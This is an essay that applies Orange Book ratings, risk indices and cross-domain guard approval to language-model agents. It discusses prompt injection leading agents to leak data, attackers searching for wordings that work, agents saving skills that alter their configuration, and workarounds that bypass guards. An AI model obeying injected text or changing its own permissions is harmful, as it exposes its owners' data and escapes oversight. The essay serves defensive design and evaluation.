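|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and control who else may use their files | Unix |
| C2 | Records show what each individual user did | RACF, an add-on for an IBM operating system |
| B1 | Labels and flow rules | GCOS with security added |
| B2 | Labels on everything visible outside the trusted computing base; attention to covert channels | Multics |
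| B3 | A trusted computing base that meets the requirements for a reference monitor | A planned redesign of Multics |
| A1 | A formally specified and verified design | SCOMP, KSOS |

Class D was for products that failed evaluation. The published Orange Book left out the examples, and vendors soon found they had misjudged it. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that the centre rated RACF only C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed the rating to RACF's failure to ensure that a new file held no data from a deleted one.

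### What A1 required

An A1 product is essentially a B3 product with better evidence. Its developer writes a formal model of the security policy and proves that the model is consistent with its axioms. The developer then writes a formal specification of the trusted computing base, covering the effects, exceptions and error messages of its operations, and shows that this specification agrees with the model. Finally, someone maps the specification to the source code, which the Orange Book allowed them to do by hand.

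The proofs therefore cover the design, and people have to check that the running program matches it. The Orange Book left proofs of the code itself to a section called "Beyond Class A1", along with checks on compilers and a rule that only cleared staff may design the system.

A1 also requires a team that knows the implementation to study the documents and code and try to break in. The system passes only if the team finds no design flaws and at most a few correctable implementation flaws, which the developer must fix before a retest. The developer must also search for covert channels with formal methods, control every change for the life of the product, and give customers a way to confirm that their copy matches the master.

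SCOMP, the Honeywell minicomputer on which contractors later built mail guards, was the first system to earn the A1 rating. According to *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1*, Honeywell asked for the evaluation in the fourth quarter of fiscal 1982, before the criteria were final. Padilla and Benzel (1985), in *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*, report that it met every A1 requirement, but add that nobody guaranteed it was free of implementation flaws. *Trusted software verification*, a case study of SCOMP, points out that most earlier work had verified kernels. Researchers knew much less about verifying trusted programs that run outside the kernel, such as a guard's downgrader.

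Even an A1 rating did not authorise anyone to use a product. Specialists still had to assess the whole installation for its particular mission (certification), and a responsible official then had to accept the remaining risk (accreditation).

### The risk index

The rating a site needed depended on its data and its users. DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), which Neugent helped to prepare, gives a formula for choosing the minimum class:

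risk index = *R*max − *R*min.

*R*max rates the most sensitive data on the system, and *R*min rates the clearance of the least-cleared user.

| Rating | Least-cleared user | Most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncleared | Unclassified |
| 1 | Uncleared, but authorised to see sensitive unclassified data | Sensitive unclassified |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential, or sensitive unclassified with categories |
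| 3 | Secret | Secret, or Confidential with categories |
| 4 | Top Secret, ordinary background investigation | Secret with categories, at most one of which contains Secret data |
| 5 | Top Secret, special background investigation | Top Secret, or Secret with two or more categories containing Secret data |
| 6 | Cleared for one category | Top Secret with categories, at most one of which contains Secret or Top Secret data |
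| 7 | Cleared for several categories | Top Secret with two or more categories containing Secret or Top Secret data |

Categories count only if some users are not authorised to see them. Top Secret data rates two points above Secret because its loss would do "exceptionally grave" damage. If the subtraction gives zero or less, the index is 1 when some user lacks authorisation for a category on the system, and 0 otherwise. The one exception is Top Secret data without categories, which also has an index of 0 with either kind of Top Secret clearance, because both kinds cover it.

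The centre then matched each index to a class. It called an environment closed if the application developers had sufficient clearances and the site's controls kept malicious code out of applications before and during use. It called all other environments open.

| Risk index | Minimum class, open environment | Minimum class, closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (system high) | C2 | C2 |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
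| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 to 7 | Beyond the technology of the time | Beyond the technology of the time |

No product could qualify for the last row by itself, so a site with that index also had to rely on locked rooms, vetted staff or administrative rules. A computer that held Top Secret files and served uncleared users fell into this row, since its index was 5 − 0 = 5.

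### The risk index of an agent

The centre defined users as people who logged in and anyone who received output, or supplied input, that no responsible person reliably reviewed for classification. A stranger whose web page the payroll assistant reads is therefore one of its users, with a rating of 0.

The centre's examples of sensitive unclassified data include financial and private information, so payroll records rate 1. The assistant's index would be 0 if only authorised staff used it, but reading the web raises it to 1. The table repeats the calculation for other agents that accept text from anyone.

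| What the agent reads besides strangers' text | *R*max − *R*min | Minimum class |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | 1 − 0 = 1 | B1 |
| Files of several law clients, each a category | 2 − 0 = 2 | B2 |
| Secret military files | 3 − 0 = 3 | B3 |
| Top Secret files | 5 − 0 = 5 | Beyond the table |

The third row assumes an open environment. An agent probably belongs in that row even if cleared staff wrote all its software, because injected text can have the same effect as malicious code while the agent runs.

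B1 may seem a low requirement for an agent that could publish a whole company's salaries. The scale measures damage to national security, but the centre allowed higher ratings where very large sums or critical data were at stake. A company would have to set its own scale, but it could keep the rule for counting users. Under that rule, the developer must count everyone who can write to the agent, including people without accounts.

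### What evaluation cost

LOCK, the secure computer that introduced type enforcement, was an attempt to meet or exceed A1. Its government contract required detailed time records, so its costs are unusually well documented. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) puts the cost at about $23 million from 1987 to 1992. Turning LOCK into a mail guard took another two years and about $9 million.

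LOCK's trusted computing base had 115,887 lines of code. Developers spent 64,448 hours on this software and another 37,581 on its formal specifications and proofs. The formal work added 58% to the hours, or about one hour for every three lines of code. Security slowed the system only slightly, since LOCK ran at about 97% of the speed of the same vendor's ordinary Unix machine.

The formal work found 68% of the security flaws detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. It helped much less with the mail guard, where only 14% of the detected flaws were of a kind that formal methods could find. Smith concludes that the methods are practical only to the extent that the properties in the formal model cover what the system needs to do. Smith (2013, *TCSEC*) adds that the team shipped the guard without completing an A1 evaluation, and that the software was hard to move to newer hardware.

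Vendors also complained that the requirements kept growing. Evaluators demanded design documents even for C2 products, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use. A 1988 entry in an online forum for evaluators and vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

Few customers wanted systems built for the higher classes. Digital Equipment cancelled its A1 project in 1990 because the market was too small, and IBM gave away a version of Unix that it had built for class B2. From the late 1980s the centre promoted a more modest goal under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner's yearly counts add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, with some products counted more than once. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only four were at A1.

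In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones. Most of the evaluated products had low ratings, so we can infer little about A1 from this. But it shows that a product can go through years of examination and documentation and earn a certificate without becoming noticeably harder to break into.

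### Certification after the Orange Book

The intelligence agencies adopted a measure similar to the risk index. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Protecting Sensitive Compartmented Information Within Information Systems*, known as DCID 6/3, gave each system a Protection Level. The level depended on the sensitivity of the system's information and on the clearances, approvals and need to know of everyone who received its output without reliable human review. Officials rated the need for integrity and availability separately.

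The 1985 definition and the one in DCID 6/3 can differ on who counts as an agent's user. Suppose the payroll assistant reads saved web pages and can reply only to the payroll officer. Under the 1985 definition, the people who wrote the pages are users because they supply input, but DCID 6/3 excludes them because they receive nothing. DCID 6/3 describes the secrecy risk more accurately here. The integrity rating still has to cover the risk that these people will mislead the assistant.

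Both definitions exclude people only if the human review is reliable. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to refuse a dangerous command, so a quick click on "approve" would hardly qualify as reliable review. If an agent's owner approves its messages that way, the recipients still count as users.

Other countries had meanwhile created their own evaluation schemes, and vendors grew tired of going through two. In 1999 the Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. Under the Common Criteria, governments or industry groups write a protection profile, which lists requirements for a type of product, and a vendor writes a security target, which describes what its product provides. Schaefer notes that this closely resembles the menu his group had rejected. A buyer can no longer rely on a single grade and has to check that the security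 target covers the dangers the buyer faces.

The Common Criteria had the same problems as the Orange Book. Evaluators again demanded extensive documents, and by 2005 some member countries doubted that the process worked. According to Lipner, the members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit.

### How a cross-domain solution wins approval today

American guards now have their own regime, run by a National Security Agency office that sets security requirements for cross-domain solutions, oversees their testing and collects intelligence about threats to them. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, its Raise the Bar strategy covers every such product that protects classified American information or that vendors export. The agency keeps the detailed standards on government networks. The requirements also change. A presentation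 by De Silva lists version 4.1 of the 2021 baseline, dated July 2022.

The steps for approving a military connection are public. Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) sets them out, and Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) still cites it as its authority. In outline, they are:

1. The unit that wants the connection describes what must cross and why. A support office checks whether it needs a cross-domain solution at all and whether an existing shared service would do.
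2. If no shared service fits, the unit chooses a product from an approved list. It may modify a product or develop a new one only if nothing on the list meets the need.
3. A certified laboratory tests new technology and significant changes to old technology. The NSA conducts or oversees attempts to break in.
4. Assessors test the product again at the site where it will run, after the developer has dealt with all high-risk findings from the laboratory.
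5. One official accepts the risk to the local system, and a department-wide committee accepts the risk to everyone else.
6. The approval lasts at most three years. Inspectors visit at least once in that time, and officials review the connection every year.

Officials must review and approve changes to a working device before anyone makes them. A unit may install several copies under one approval, but only if they have the same hardware, software and configuration and pass the same types of data through the same filters. Heckman and colleagues complain that ordinary adaptation is slow because officials approve most guards for a single configuration and must re-evaluate every variation.

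Site approval can catch problems that a product rating misses. For example, a guard that works in the laboratory may be installed with the wrong supplier on its address list. The committee can also reject a connection that is safe for the unit requesting it but dangerous for a neighbouring one.

### Ways around the delay

The Defense Department has a faster route for urgent operations. The committee's chair can grant interim approval within 24 to 48 hours, and the full committee must consider the connection afterwards. A unit may also ask for an exception to use a product that is not on the list, provided it has a plan to replace the product.

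Designated staff may also carry data between networks on removable media, without using the guard, if a senior official in their own organisation approves. They must mark and account for the disks, but no filters like the guard's examine the data unless the organisation adds them.

Individual users have found informal workarounds. Kurt Volker, an American diplomat, said he texted from his personal phone because he could not get into his government one. His problem was a password rather than a missing certificate, but a company that takes months to approve an agent should expect the same response, because employees can paste the documents into a personal account on the day they need the answer.

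### What evaluators could certify in an agent

The Orange Book let most of a highly rated system go unexamined. If the reference monitor is strong enough, the programs it controls can be completely untrusted, because nothing they do can break the policy. A trusted subject isn't exempt from examination. Heckman and colleagues point out that a transfer guard extends the policy of the operating system beneath it, so evaluators have to examine the guard as part of the trusted computing base. The evaluation of GEMSOS at A1 had covered only single-level applications.

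The same division applies to an agent. If the payroll assistant can read salaries and send unchecked messages to the web, its language model is inside the trusted computing base. If a gateway keeps the assistant from spanning both levels, the model can move outside the base, and evaluators can concentrate on the gateway. The table shows what they could establish about each part.

| Part | What evaluators could establish | What would remain open |
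|---|---|---|
| Guard on tool calls | Every call passes through it, and the model cannot alter it | Whether permitted text reveals a secret |
| Policy engine | It applies the written rules correctly to every possible call | Whether the rules are right |
| Label store | A result gets the join of its inputs' labels, and only authorised programs can lower a label | Whether the first labels were right |
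| Sandbox | A program reaches only the files and addresses on its list | What a listed service does on the program's behalf |
| Language model | How it behaved on the inputs that testers tried | How it will behave on all other inputs |

The first four are ordinary programs whose behaviour a developer can specify. For example, the policy engine must block any payment above £500. An evaluator can state this requirement precisely and try to prove that the engine meets it for every amount.

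The model has no such specification. A1 would require its developer to describe formally what it does with every input, and nobody has a formal definition of an email that "reveals nothing the supplier should not know". The model could not meet even B3, the class below A1, because B3 requires developers to separate the security-relevant code from the rest, and nobody can yet divide a model's parameters that way.

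Developers can sometimes move a requirement from the model to the software around it. If an agent may send only replies from an approved list of 16, a short program can reject everything else, and evaluators can verify that program completely. They still can't certify that the model will choose replies to help the customer rather than to leak a key through its choices.

### Proofs of the surrounding code

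Proofs about ordinary programs take so much work that they have usually been practical only for small, important ones. LOCK's formal work took about 21 person-years, assuming 1,800 hours a year, and mainly covered the design. Verifying the code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, later took 20 person-years.

Language models may reduce the human effort of formal verification by writing the proofs. A program can check each proof, so users need not trust the model that wrote it. They still need to read the statement that was proved, because a correct proof may establish the wrong property.

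Such a proof would usually cover a narrower property than the security of the whole program. For example, it might show that a guard's parser cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An attacker could then no longer use a memory error to take over the parser, provided the guard gave it only inputs within that size.

A verified parser would still let through the purchasing officer's sentence about the second source. Most of the flaws detected in the mail guard built from LOCK were outside the reach of formal methods. If proofs become cheap enough, a company could reasonably demand verified code for the first four parts in the table, but it would still lack a definition of what the model ought to do.

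### What a clean test shows

Developers have to test the model instead. Suppose they expose an agent to 3,000 hostile emails, chosen independently and at random from the kind it will receive, and it leaks nothing. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent leaks in at most about one in 1,000 exposures. If it receives 1,000 such emails a day, it could still leak about once a day.

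The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show it. To bring the limit down to one leak a year, or one in 365,000 exposures, the developers would need about

3 × 365,000 ≈ 1.1 million

clean trials. A single leak among them would raise the limit again.

Test emails are rarely independent. If the 3,000 emails are rewordings of 30 basic attacks, the agent may resist every version of one attack for the same reason. In the worst case, the developers have only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to nearly 10%.

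A random sample of emails can estimate how often an agent makes mistakes in ordinary mail, but it gives no comparable limit against an attacker, who searches for wording that works. Suppose one wording in a million works. A random test of 3,000 wordings has only a 0.3% chance of including one, but an attacker can search for one with feedback from an agent of the same type and then send it to every company that uses the model.

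Military evaluators had people search systems for weak points. In 1970 a Pentagon task force led by Willis Ware called for periodic attempts to break into shared computers, and strongly recommended that outsiders carry out some of them. Evaluators should test agents the same way and report how much effort the attackers put in, because a failed attack is better evidence of security if the attackers had a month and full knowledge of the system than if they had only an afternoon.

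### Approval when the model keeps changing

Anthropic released at least four models between November 2025 and July 2026. At about that pace, an agent whose developer always adopted the latest model would use around a dozen models during one three-year approval.

Evaluators of ordinary software can limit how much they re-examine in each new version. The NSA evaluated GEMSOS together with a plan for keeping its rating as the product changed. When a cross-domain product that has passed its tests is changed, the Department of Defense requires laboratories to retest only the security controls that the change affects. This works because engineers can trace what depends on the altered code. Retraining a model may change its response to any input, so evaluators can't assume that any of the old test results still hold.

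A developer could keep the approved model for the full three years, so that the test results still described the model in use. But attackers would have three years to study it, and newer models have tended to resist injection better. Alternatively, the developer could repeat the tests for every release. For a target of one leak a year, each round would require over a million trials, not counting adaptive attacks.

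For most high-stakes actions, it is better to approve the system on the assumption that the model may request anything. The evidence then concerns the guard, the labels and the sandbox, so it remains valid when the model is replaced, as long as the tools and rules stay the same. The developer would still need to test whether the new model does its work properly. This approach does not cover releases that depend on the model's judgement, such as an email in free prose. For those, the developer must either repeat the tests when the model changes or have a person decide.

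An agent can change even if its model stays the same. A new tool or an edit to a tool's permissions can widen the agent's span. Agents can also change themselves, as some did in the PixelLeak case by saving a reusable skill. Under the military rules, each saved skill would change an approved configuration, so officials would have to review it before it took effect. An agent that rewrites its own instructions every day can't operate under such a rule. Its developer would have to keep the instructions fixed or treat saved skills as untrusted data that can never add a permission.

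### Government rules that apply to agents

The military policy predates language-model agents, but its scope depends on where information moves, whatever program moves it. If an agent on a Secret network drafts messages for an unclassified one, the messages must pass through an approved cross-domain solution. Good test scores alone would not qualify the agent to serve as that solution. It would have to enter the approval process as new technology, and laboratory assessors would have to evaluate the model itself.

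The policy also prohibits the downward cascade described in the previous section unless an isolated device enforces the rules at each step. Where different products are available, it recommends considering one between Unclassified and Secret and another between Secret and Top Secret. For agents, the equivalent would be to avoid using the same model on both sides of a boundary, since the same wording might defeat both instances.

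In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's catalogue, adapted to a particular use. American assessors already use one for guards, together with Raise the Bar, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*. An overlay gives developers and assessors a common list of controls to check, but it does not specify how many clean trials are enough or who may accept the remaining risk.

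For a military connection, the local official and the department-wide committee must accept that risk in writing. The military policy doesn't apply to a private company's payroll assistant, so unless the company appoints someone to approve changes, the developer who adds a web tool also decides, perhaps without noticing, that strangers are now among the assistant's users.
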